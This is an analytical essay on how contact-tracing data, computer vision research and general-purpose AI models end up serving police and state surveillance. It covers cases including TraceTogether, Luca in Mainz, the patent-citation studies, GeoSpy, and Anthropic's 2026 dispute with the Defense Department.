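Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of TraceTogether, told Parliament on 5 June 2020 that its data "is only used for contact tracing" and that the health ministry would access it only if the user tested positive (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). By January 2021, 78 per cent of residents were taking part, and the government had announced that people would have to use TraceTogether to enter places such as shopping malls.

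On 4 January an MP asked whether police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed police to obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The same day, Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that TraceTogether's website still carried a promise to use the data only for contact tracing.

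Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." In the same speech, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), he said police could get the data by ordering someone to produce their phone or token. He argued that the CPC already applied to bank and phone records, and that it would be unreasonable to deny police any class of data when they were investigating murder or terrorism.

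Many people would agree with him about murder, but they had installed the app after a minister told them something else. Neither the system nor the law had changed since Balakrishnan gave that assurance, so the police already had the power and the assurance was wrong when he gave it.

The government responded with a law that Parliament passed on 2 February, one day after its introduction. It limited access that police already had, whereas Eurodac's 2013 law had opened a database to them. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) let police use contact tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including killings, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. People could refuse an order that went beyond these, and an official who misused the data could face two years in prison or a fine of S$20,000. Ministers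 could not add offences to the list by themselves. Once a system was no longer needed against COVID-19, the government had to delete its data.

The law also covered SafeEntry, Singapore's national check-in system, which recorded the places people entered. Ministers had often pointed out that TraceTogether didn't track locations, but police could get some location data from SafeEntry. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that police access also extended to BluePass, a contact tracing device for migrant workers.

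The opposition Progress Singapore Party voted against the bill and urged the government to keep its original promise (Fan, 2021, *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*). Sylvia Lim (2021), an opposition MP, argued that the government could have avoided the anger by being clear about police access from the start. That might have been more honest, but fewer people might have installed the app.

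Up to then, police had asked for TraceTogether data once, to investigate a murder in May 2020, and had got nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app. Tan disclosed this in a speech closing the debate on the bill (2021). He also promised that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, with approval from the Criminal Investigation Department. Parliament voted to keep police access to the data, although it had not yet helped them.

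It is hard to tell how much the episode damaged trust. By 1 February more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or token, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), slightly more than in early January. But people who expected to need TraceTogether to go shopping had a good reason to get it even if they distrusted the government.

### Luca and a death in Mainz

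Germany first considered a centralised design for its official Corona-Warn-App, then launched the app in June 2020 on the Apple and Google system. In 2021 most German states also adopted Luca, a privately developed app that replaced the paper guest lists kept by restaurants. Guests checked in with a QR code, and if one turned out to be infected, the local health office could get the others' names and phone numbers.

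Luca stored a record of every visit on a central server, with two layers of encryption. The restaurant held the key to the outer layer and health offices held the key to the inner one, so neither could identify a guest without the other. In March 2021, Stadler, Lueks and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System* that the server's operator could bypass the encryption if it misbehaved or someone coerced it, and that only rules and procedures guarded against this.

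On 29 November 2021 a man fell as he left a restaurant in Mainz, suffered severe head injuries and died a few days later. Police and prosecutors wanted witnesses and asked the health office for Luca's records. The health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to get them (Murphy, 2022, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). It obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca's operator and passed them to the investigators, and police then questioned the guests.

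This was illegal because Germany's Infection Protection Act allowed officials to use such data only for contact tracing, with no exception for serious crime. The state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, opened proceedings and complained that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or ignored it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). The authorities involved admitted breaking the rules.

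Police in Singapore had got nothing, but investigators in Mainz got the names they wanted even though German law was stricter. Nobody had to break the encryption, because the request came from a health office that was entitled to use the system and gave a false reason for doing so. Stadler and colleagues had worried mainly about the server's operator.

The same trick would not have given police any names from the Corona-Warn-App. A false report of infection would have sent alerts to some phones, and police would have learned who received them only if those people came forward. In 2021 the app also added a check-in feature that stored a record of visits on the user's phone, so restaurants could have used it instead of a central guest list. Health offices would then have had no names to call, which was why many of them wanted Luca.

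### Design, law and politics

Singapore and Germany differed in much more than their apps. Singapore's police have broad powers to demand data, and its governing party has a large majority. A government that worries about police access may be more likely to choose a decentralised design, in which case politics would explain both the design and the restraint. Comparing the two countries therefore can't show how much protection the decentralised design added.

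Australia's COVIDSafe app used Singapore's centralised protocol, but under stricter law. In May 2020, the Australian parliament made it a crime to use the data for ordinary police investigations. Even so, Hoepman notes that Australian intelligence agencies were found to have collected some of it "incidentally".

Luca and the Corona-Warn-App make a better comparison because they operated under the same laws and police. But Luca recorded who had visited a particular restaurant, while the Corona-Warn-App's main function was to record which phones had been close together, not where they had been. A detective looking for witnesses would find Luca's records more useful, wherever they were stored. Police had also used restaurants' paper lists in 2020, so using visitor records this way didn't depend on an app.

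What the table shows about Anna and Ben still holds, because police can't obtain a register that doesn't exist, whatever the country's laws or politics. One failed request in Singapore and one illegal search in Mainz are too few cases to show how often police would have used such a register.

### What health authorities gave up

In Singapore, an infected person's phone could give contact tracers a preliminary list of people to quarantine. Under the decentralised design, health authorities got no list. They learned of an exposed person only if that person called them, and they couldn't check whether people who received an alert stayed at home.

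Troncoso and colleagues deliberately limited their system, stating that it would not try to find infection hotspots, monitor infected people or supply data for research. Epidemiologists could reasonably object that a pandemic is a bad time to throw away data on how a disease spreads. Troncoso and colleagues argued that Bluetooth records couldn't show who had infected whom anyway, and that an untested technology should do one job first.

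Both designs needed large numbers of users, because an app detects an encounter only if both people have it. If a share *p* of the population uses the app, and people meet without regard to who has it, the app can detect at most *p*² of encounters. *Contact Tracing* (2020) gives early figures for several European countries. In June 2020 about 16 per cent of Germans had the official app, which could therefore cover about 2.6 per cent of encounters. In France, where the government kept a centralised design, about 3 per cent had the app, so it could cover fewer than one encounter in a thousand. It had sent only 14 alerts by early July. With 78 per cent uptake, Singapore's app and token could cover about 61 per cent of encounters.

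Singapore's government reported that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average time for tracing contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. The figure is the government's own and doesn't separate the effect of TraceTogether from that of SafeEntry. In the United States, a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found only limited data on whether contact-tracing apps worked.

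The best evidence for the decentralised design comes from England and Wales, whose app used the Apple and Google system. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented about 284,000 cases by the end of 2020, or 594,000 by a second method. The estimates differ widely, and people in areas where many installed the app may have been more careful in other ways. Still, the result suggests an app can slow an epidemic without giving the government a record of who met whom. It doesn't show whether a centralised app would have prevented more cases, since countries also differed in testing, quarantine rules and the number of infections.

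### Apple and Google's conditions

Technical limits on iPhones restricted governments' choice between the designs. TraceTogether worked poorly on an iPhone unless the user kept the app open, because the phone stopped scanning for other phones when the app was running in the background. Balakrishnan told Parliament that repeated discussions with Apple had produced no satisfactory solution. In June 2020 Singapore decided against the Apple and Google system and turned to its own token, an option that many countries would have found too expensive or too slow.

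Governments that used the companies' system had to accept the companies' terms. Only public health authorities could offer an app, they could use it only against COVID-19, and the app could not ask for the phone's location. These limits on surveillance are sensible, but two American companies set them for elected governments, and Hoepman objects that they did so without any oversight. A health ministry that wanted to know where infections were happening could not overrule the companies, even with its parliament's support.

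Hoepman also doubts that the system is as secure as it looks. The phone compares identifiers privately, but an app could secretly send the result to a government server, and the main safeguard against this is the companies' checks on apps. Removing an app doesn't remove the tracing code from the operating system. He imagines police reporting a murder victim's phone as "infected" to find out who had been near it. About a year later, the health office in Mainz simulated an infection to get Luca's records. With the Apple and Google system, police would also need people to install an app that secretly reported its matches and had passed both companies' checks.

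## 2022 to 2025: measuring how much vision research reaches surveillance

YOLO, MegaFace and DukeMTMC became well known partly because people objected to how police and armies might use them, so they can't show how often computer vision research ends up in surveillance. Two studies have tried to measure this across the field, with very different results. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that 5.5 per cent of computer vision papers dealt with tasks suited to watching people. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) looked only at papers cited by patents, and found that at least one surveillance patent cited 79 per cent of those from the 2010s. *Nature* published this second study in 2025 as *Computer-vision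 research powers surveillance technology*.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because the teams counted different things:

| | CSET | Kalluri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | about 260,000 in English, 2015–2019 | more than 19,000 from one leading conference, 1990–2020 |
| Evidence | the task named in the title or abstract | words in later patents that cite the paper |
| What counts as surveillance | six tasks that involve people | any of 57 words, from "surveillance" to "street" |
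| A paper on detecting objects in general | not counted | counted if one citing patent contains a listed word |
| Result | 5.5% of all papers | 79% of papers with a citing patent, 2010s |

### Counting papers by task

Acharya and colleagues used one program to pick out the computer vision papers from a collection of more than 100 million publications, and another to extract the research tasks that each paper mentioned. They went through the hundred most common tasks of 2019, along with the fastest-growing ones, and chose six with clear uses in surveillance:

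- face recognition
- person re-identification across cameras
- action recognition, such as telling whether someone is running
- emotion recognition
- crowd counting
- face spoofing detection, which catches people trying to fool a face recognition system

They searched for 39 terms that researchers use for these tasks and found about 14,000 papers. The share barely changed over the five years. In 2019 it was 4 per cent in the United States and the European Union, 6 per cent in China, and 7 to 8 per cent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Chinese researchers wrote more than a third of all the surveillance papers, mainly because they wrote so many computer vision papers overall.

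This method counts some harmless work. A paper on face recognition may be about unlocking phones, and one on crowd counting may help a shop decide how many tills to open. The method also leaves out some work that helps surveillance, such as recognising the same vehicle on different cameras. Even with broad terms like "video surveillance" and "public safety" added, the total would have stayed below 7 per cent.

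The more serious omission is general-purpose research, such as object detection. It appeared in about half of the 68,400 papers from 2019 in which the program found a task. Acharya and colleagues illustrate why this matters with that year's most cited paper on person re-identification, which reported high accuracy at following people across six cameras in a supermarket. The paper suggested that most of the recent progress had come from better ways of training neural networks in general, not from methods designed for re-identification.

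The 5.5 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of researchers who work openly on recognising and tracking people. It is a poor measure of drift, because research that starts out neutral and later becomes useful to police would mostly be in the half that CSET left out.

### Reading 100 papers and 100 patents

Kalluri and colleagues studied patents instead. They took the papers of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential conference, and used an existing citation database to find the patents that cite them (downstream patents). Inventors usually say in a patent what their invention is for, which academic authors often don't do in their papers.

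A team of six then read 100 papers and 100 downstream patents, all drawn at random from the 2010s. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that its method was claimed or shown to extract. Half of the documents had more than one coder, and the coders settled disagreements by discussion.

| What the document extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35 | 27 |
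| Whole bodies | 36 | 38 |
| Spaces such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1 | 5 |
| **All human data** | **90** | **86** |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" or similar | 9 | 13 |
| Only non-human things | 1 | 1 |

Nature Asia's press release *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025) reports that the totals of 90 and 86 per cent also appear in the *Nature* version. These totals don't measure the share of research meant for surveillance. A program that finds the desks in a picture of an office extracts data about a human space, but it doesn't watch anyone. Counting only bodies and body parts gives 71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents, which is still a large majority. Some of that work also has little to do with surveillance, such as software that lets a games console follow a player's hands.

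The team also noted purposes. Some patents mentioned personalised advertising, and one proposed automated patrols of the American borders with Canada and Mexico. Such uses appeared more often in patents than in papers, but the preprint gives no count for either. The preprint describes the surveillance it documents as "fully anticipated by authors". The hand coding doesn't support a claim that strong, because it shows that most researchers knew their methods worked on people but not how many of them named surveillance as a use.

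The readers also looked for any technology that would keep all the data under the control of the person it described, as a health monitor might, and found none in the 200 documents. But few of the papers discussed storage, so this may only mean that vision researchers leave such decisions to whoever builds the product.

### The rise from 50 to 79 per cent

The 23,000 patents were too many to read, so Kalluri and colleagues searched them for 57 words and phrases they had chosen during the hand coding. They classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of these terms, and about 11,000 did. They then counted the papers cited by at least one surveillance patent.

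The comparison covers eight years of conferences in each decade. It stops at 2017 because inventors had not had time to cite many of the later papers. In the 1990s, 664 papers had a downstream patent, and 50 per cent of those papers had a surveillance patent. In the 2010s, 2,327 papers had a downstream patent, and the share with a surveillance patent was 79 per cent.

1990s: 0.50 × 664 ≈ 332

2010s: 0.79 × 2,327 ≈ 1,838

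1,838 / 332 ≈ 5.5

This is the fivefold rise that the press reported. Most of it comes from a 3.5-fold increase in the number of papers that patents cite. If the share of those papers with surveillance patents had stayed at 50 per cent, there would have been about 1,164 of them in the 2010s, 832 more than in the 1990s. The higher share added another 674. Papers whose patents contained none of the listed words also increased, from about 332 to 489.

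The 79 per cent also leaves out every paper that no patent cites. If patents cited, for example, half of a conference's papers, only about 40 per cent of all its papers would be cited by a surveillance patent. The true share is hard to work out because the preprint's totals are inconsistent. It reports 11,917 papers with downstream patents over the three decades, of which 2,991 are from the 1990s and 2010s. That would leave almost 9,000 for the 2000s, nearly four times as many as in the 2010s. This is hard to believe of a growing field, so the 11,917 probably counts something else.

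### What the keywords catch

Some words on the list, such as "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", are strong evidence that a patent involves surveillance. Others, including "street", "office", "hand", "purchase" and "recommend", are much weaker evidence. A patent for a car that brakes when someone steps into the road would almost certainly contain "pedestrian", and so would count as a surveillance patent. It isn't one by the definition used here, because braking doesn't require identifying the pedestrian and isn't meant to sort or control anyone.

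Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, answered this objection in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. He said that a self-driving car collects images of people without their consent, and that police have asked for such footage as evidence. Both points are true, but police can use the footage because the car recorded it and the company kept it. They could do the same with footage from a dashboard camera that can't detect pedestrians. His example shows function creep in stored video, but it is little evidence of where research on detecting pedestrians leads.

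The team checked the list by reading ten randomly chosen patents for each word and dropping words that proved unreliable. They dropped "store", for example, because it usually referred to computer memory. Ten patents is a small sample, though. If a word were misleading in one patent out of five, a sample of ten would include no misleading example about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). The list also can't be catching everything, since fewer than half of the patents contained any of the words.

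The figure for papers, 79 per cent, is higher than the 48 per cent for patents because a paper counts if even one of the patents citing it is a surveillance patent. If patents cite a paper independently of one another, the chance that the paper counts is 48 per cent with one citing patent, 73 per cent with two and 86 per cent with three. The real effect would be smaller, because patents that cite the same paper tend to resemble each other. Even so, if papers from the 2010s attracted more patents each than papers from the 1990s, the share of papers that count would have risen without any change in what the patents were for. Measuring the share of patents with a listed word in each decade would avoid this problem.

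A comparison with another field would help even more. Kalluri and colleagues didn't apply their word list to patents that cite research on other subjects, such as speech recognition or databases, where words like "security" and "purchase" would also appear. If the figure for databases were 70 per cent, the result for computer vision would mostly reflect how people write patents. If it were 20 per cent, the case against computer vision would be very strong.

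The same uncertainty affects the finding that surveillance is normal across the field. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, 74 per cent had most of those papers cited by surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 per cent of countries and 69 per cent of subfields. This is good evidence that the flagged patents don't all draw on a few laboratories. But the common subfields behind them include computer graphics, and the percentages can't show whether surveillance products draw on nearly everything in computer vision or the list flags too many patents.

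### What a patent citation shows

Kalluri and colleagues describe papers as "used in" the patents that cite them, but a patent may cite a paper without using its research. In the United States, applicants must disclose all the relevant earlier work they know of, and a court may refuse to enforce their patent if they don't. They therefore have good reason to cite anything that might matter.

*Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely patents resemble the papers they cite. The researchers used citations from the same database project as Kalluri and colleagues, but covered every field of science. Their program calculated an embedding for each patent and paper, as face recognition programs do for faces. For each patent, they listed the 1,000 most similar earlier papers. Only 13 per cent of 15.9 million citations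 were to a paper on the citing patent's list. American patents were about 7 percentage points less likely than European ones to cite a paper on their list, after allowing for the type of technology and other differences.

It is hard for a paper to rank among the 1,000 closest when there are many millions, and an inventor can rely on a paper about a rather different subject. For example, a patent for a shop camera may depend on a method for sharpening blurred pictures. Patents in physics, the category that includes most computing, also cited similar papers more often than other patents did. The 13 per cent figure therefore suggests that a citation by itself is weak evidence that an invention needed the paper, but not that the other 87 per cent of citations are padding.

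Patents show fairly well what companies thought they might sell, but finding out what police use requires looking at contracts. Companies patent many things they never build, and police can buy systems made from free code that nobody has patented.

### Is it a lower bound?

Kalluri and colleagues think the true extent of surveillance is probably greater than they measured. For a small number of patents, their software could search only the abstract. A word search would also miss the patents and papers that deal with people without mentioning them. The citation database contained only 78 per cent of the links that existed, although more than 99 per cent of those it did contain were correct when people checked them by hand.

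All of these gaps make the count too low, while misleading keywords make it too high. Calling the result a lower bound requires knowing that more patents were missed than wrongly included. The team could have estimated both numbers by reading a few hundred patents with a listed word and a few hundred without, and counting how many in each group were for surveillance.

### People as "objects"

Papers and patents often use the word "object" for people, which is one reason a word search misses some of these documents. One paper in the hand-coded sample defines "objects" to include both things and human body parts. Another, about a surveillance system, uses "moving object" for people, animals and vehicles. A third describes a way of classifying objects and never mentions people in its text, but its first figure has the labels "person", "people" and "person sitting" in tiny print.

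Pratyusha Ria Kalluri told 404 Media that patent lawyers had deliberately worked to establish "object" as a term that includes people. Her colleague Myra Cheng said that calling people objects makes it easier to ignore what a method might do to them. Much of this usage has a more innocent explanation. An object detector handles "person" in the same way as "dog" or "car", so a researcher who has improved the method for every label has a good technical reason to use a general word.

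An ethics committee that searched submissions for "person" or "face" would have missed the third paper. Leaving people out of the text can also make a paper look neutral, which is a problem for any definition of neutral research that depends on what authors write, including the one used here.

There is little evidence that this language has become more common. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, said in its announcement that jargon has increasingly hidden surveillance. But the preprint gives examples of such language without counting how often it appears each year. Its one measurement of language over time suggests that authors have become more open, at least in their titles. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of titles in the 1990s, while "person" and "action" were typical of the 2010s. In the hand-coded sample, only 9 papers and 13 patents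 left it unclear whether they dealt with people, so vague language can't have hidden more than a small part of the total.

### How others read the results

Jathan Sadowski, who wrote the commentary that *Nature* published with the study, accepted its main conclusion and described "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications", as quoted by Nature Asia. Some of the publicity went much further. Under the headline *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Scimex claimed that most computer vision research "is for spying on people", something neither team measured. Trinity College Dublin listed Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where SenseTime began, as the institutions "producing the most surveillance". They had published the most papers linked to surveillance patents, but large institutions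 with many papers would rank near the top of almost any such list.

*Abstracted Away* (2026) is partly an account by graduate students who came across the study in the first month of their degrees. They had hoped their work on AI would improve people's lives, and began to ask whether it would help oppressive governments instead.

### Conference sponsors

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied the sponsors of the field's three main conferences rather than patents. They listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the conferences between 2004 and 2024, then searched the sponsors' websites, news reports and six public databases for links to military or surveillance work. They found such links for 44 per cent of the sponsors (29 per cent military and 15 per cent surveillance). The surveillance figure is too low because they labelled companies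 that did both as military. About a third of the companies with links didn't advertise them.

Surveillance companies were almost absent from the conferences until about 2014, when face recognition improved sharply, and their numbers then grew. This suggests they came once the research was good enough to sell. Unlike the agencies that paid for much of the early face recognition research, they can't have set the field's direction from the start.

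Sponsorship is evidence about companies rather than papers, so a large firm with one defence contract counts the same as one that makes only police cameras. Garcia and Katirai say their data can't show whether sponsorship caused anything. A funder's name can also mislead. NATO helped pay for research on finding landmines by using drones to watch trained honeybees, which gather near explosives. An army could use the method to prepare an advance, but most people killed or injured by landmines are civilians.

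Garcia and Katirai's most telling example is a contest at a 2020 conference, with 151 participants, to make face verification equally accurate for people of different genders and skin colours. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, paid for the prizes of €1,000 and €500 and helped label the photographs. They report that Israeli authorities use its systems in the occupied Palestinian territories, and argue that a company selling software to monitor Arab communities would want it to work well on darker skin, since face recognition has tended to make more mistakes on people who aren't white. They don't show that AnyVision used any of the entries. Fewer mistakes would protect some people from wrongful arrest, as many participants presumably intended, but would also make the software more useful for tracking them.

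## 2023 to 2026: general-purpose models and the terms on which they are sold

To turn a computer vision paper into a surveillance product, somebody normally has to collect data, train a program and write software around it. General-purpose AI models remove much of that work. The best known are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and often pictures, and follow instructions in ordinary language. A single model can describe a video, guess where a photograph was taken, translate a conversation, or judge whether the same person wrote two sets of posts.

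A customer can put the model to a new use by writing a new instruction, called a prompt. A phone company might ask it to sort 10,000 customer messages by type of complaint. A security ministry with the same messages could ask which senders seem hostile to the government. Neither customer needs a researcher, but both still need the messages, so access to data matters as much as it did for Eurodac or Clearview. However, there may be no separate research project for an ethics board or a journal to object to, and no new purchase for a city council to vote on. Much therefore depends on the supplier's usage policy, which says what customers may not do with the product.

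### Finding the person behind an account

Many people post online under invented names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how often a language model could identify them. To avoid exposing anyone who was trying to stay anonymous, the team chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts, and the team removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, then searched the web for the person described.

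The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong one 25 times, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Researchers judge such a tool by its recall, the share of people it finds, and its precision, the share of its answers that are right:

recall = 226 / 338 ≈ 67 per cent

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90 per cent

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were much easier to find than most because they had not hidden their names. Everyone in the test also had a LinkedIn page. Suppose police try 1,000 accounts, and only 100 of the owners have left enough on the web to be found. If the agent finds 67 of those 100, and names the wrong person for 7.4 per cent of all the accounts, as it did in the test, it will give 67 right names and 74 wrong ones, so more than half of its answers will be wrong.

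The team also tested a method for matching thousands of accounts at once, which uses embeddings to find likely candidates and a language model to choose among them. When tuned so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, it linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. A version of the method researchers once used to identify people from their Netflix ratings linked 0.1 per cent. Among people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, the new method made only 2.8 per cent of the possible links at the same precision, probably because opinions about films reveal less than remarks about one's job.

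A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but would have needed hours for each person. The agent cost between $1 and $4 a search, so an agency that could once afford to investigate a few dozen critics could run searches on 1,000 for at most $4,000. Lermen and colleagues withheld the agent and its exact prompts to prevent misuse. This will hinder a jealous former partner more than a government, because by their account models anyone can buy can already do such searches.

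### PIGEON and GeoSpy

Photographs can also reveal where people are. In GeoGuessr, an online game with tens of millions of players, people look at a street scene and guess where in the world it is. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a program from Stanford University that plays the game.

1. The team divided the map into cells that mostly follow administrative borders, and adjusted them so that each contained enough training pictures.
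2. They started with CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures with captions. They trained it further on captions giving a picture's region, its climate and the side of the road on which people drive.
3. They trained the program to name the right cell, with partial credit for near misses.
4. The program compares a new picture with groups of known pictures in the likeliest cells, and returns a pair of coordinates.

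The partial credit for naming cell *i* is

*e*^(−(*d*ᵢ − *d*₀) / 75),

where *d*₀ is the distance in kilometres from the picture's true location to the centre of the correct cell, and *d*ᵢ is the distance to the centre of cell *i*. If the correct centre is 20 kilometres away and a neighbouring one is 95, naming the neighbour earns *e*^(−1), or about 0.37. A cell 1,000 kilometres away earns practically nothing. Earlier programs got no hint that a guess in the next valley was better than one on another continent.

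PIGEON placed 40.4 per cent of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location and beat one of the world's best players in all six games. It worked from four pictures that together showed the whole scene. A second version needed only one photograph of the kind people post online.

This research had a neutral purpose, since Haas and colleagues set out to win a game and improve on earlier results. They asked later researchers to consider safety, and they published their code but withheld the trained network because of the risk to privacy. Anyone who wanted a copy would have had to gather the pictures and train the network again.

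Others were already building photo-location tools. Around 2023 Dan Heinen, then an AI research engineer at a defence company, announced one called GeoSpy on Reddit. He had made it with his twin brothers as a side project, according to Silverman's *AI-enabled geolocation* (2025). There is no sign that GeoSpy used PIGEON's code, and Stanford's decision could hardly have stopped it.

Members of the public used GeoSpy for months, and some asked for help stalking particular women, which Heinen pushed back against. His firm, Graylark Technologies, closed the tool to the public after a reporter contacted him for 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*. By then the firm was marketing it to police and government agencies. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* quotes an October 2024 email to the firm from a Los Angeles robbery and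 homicide officer: "Let's start with one seat/license (me)." Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office later bought access, as 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reported.

GeoSpy can sometimes identify the exact building where a photo was taken, even an indoor photo with no window in view. That could help a detective find a kidnapped child. Heinen also shared a video showing how to use the tool in relation to undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles. Closing the public version protected people from private stalkers and left the firm with government customers, much like Clearview's settlement in Illinois.

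A police force may soon not need a specialist tool to work out where a photograph was taken. Haas and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had already used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, for this task. Heinen, who sells a specialist tool, told Silverman that using a language model for it was like doing surgery with a chainsaw instead of a scalpel. He may well be right about precision, but knowing the town is enough for many purposes, and the police force may already be paying for a general-purpose model.

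### What OpenAI found in its logs

OpenAI can examine how people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, and publishes some of what it finds. In February 2025 it banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool that probably came from China, according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025).

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes several more users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT for project plans for a "probe" that would scan sites such as X, Facebook and TikTok for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when Uyghurs classed as "high-risk" were travelling. Others asked who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government,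 and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave this last group only public information, which didn't include the answers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports another case. A user described tactics for targeting critics of China, and OpenAI's investigators found matching activity online, some of it aimed at dissidents in other countries.

These users mostly wanted help with office work. In the October cases they did not use ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used the tools they described. The cases are still good evidence of intent, because few people draft a plan for tracking Uyghur travellers unless they want it carried out.

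OpenAI's reports on banned accounts are poor evidence of how common such uses are, or of which governments are involved. OpenAI calls its October findings a limited snapshot, based on individuals rather than institutions that had adopted its models. It also presents this work as part of a campaign for "democratic AI" against authoritarian rivals, which gives it a reason to publicise Chinese cases. An American agency that analyses social media under a contract with OpenAI would not appear in a list of banned accounts.

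To find such users, OpenAI also has to examine what its customers type. Enforcing a ban on surveillance thoroughly therefore involves some monitoring of customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms prohibited this type of use.

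Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the result in a memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians," he wrote. The reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, so Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) dates the announcement to 25 September.

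Microsoft could act quickly because the services ran on its own computers. But to respect customer privacy, it had not looked at the ministry's files and relied on its own accounts, emails and other business records. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access". Without people willing to talk to journalists, the ban on mass surveillance might have had no effect.

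It is unclear how much the withdrawal disrupted the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

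### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company never barred them from surveillance in general. By January 2026, its terms for the Defense Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the surveillance clause did not protect people of other nationalities.

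Anthropic also had no way to enforce the policy. Judge Rita Lin called it "a purely contractual limit" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Once the department had a model on its systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. The dispute then moved quickly:

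| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with the company |
| 3–4 March | The department formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
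| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic in California |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Congress wrote the supply chain law used in the California case to keep out hostile suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could or would do this. On 24 February Hegseth had threatened to use another law to force the company to supply Claude, which would have meant treating it as essential. The day after the designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge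 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

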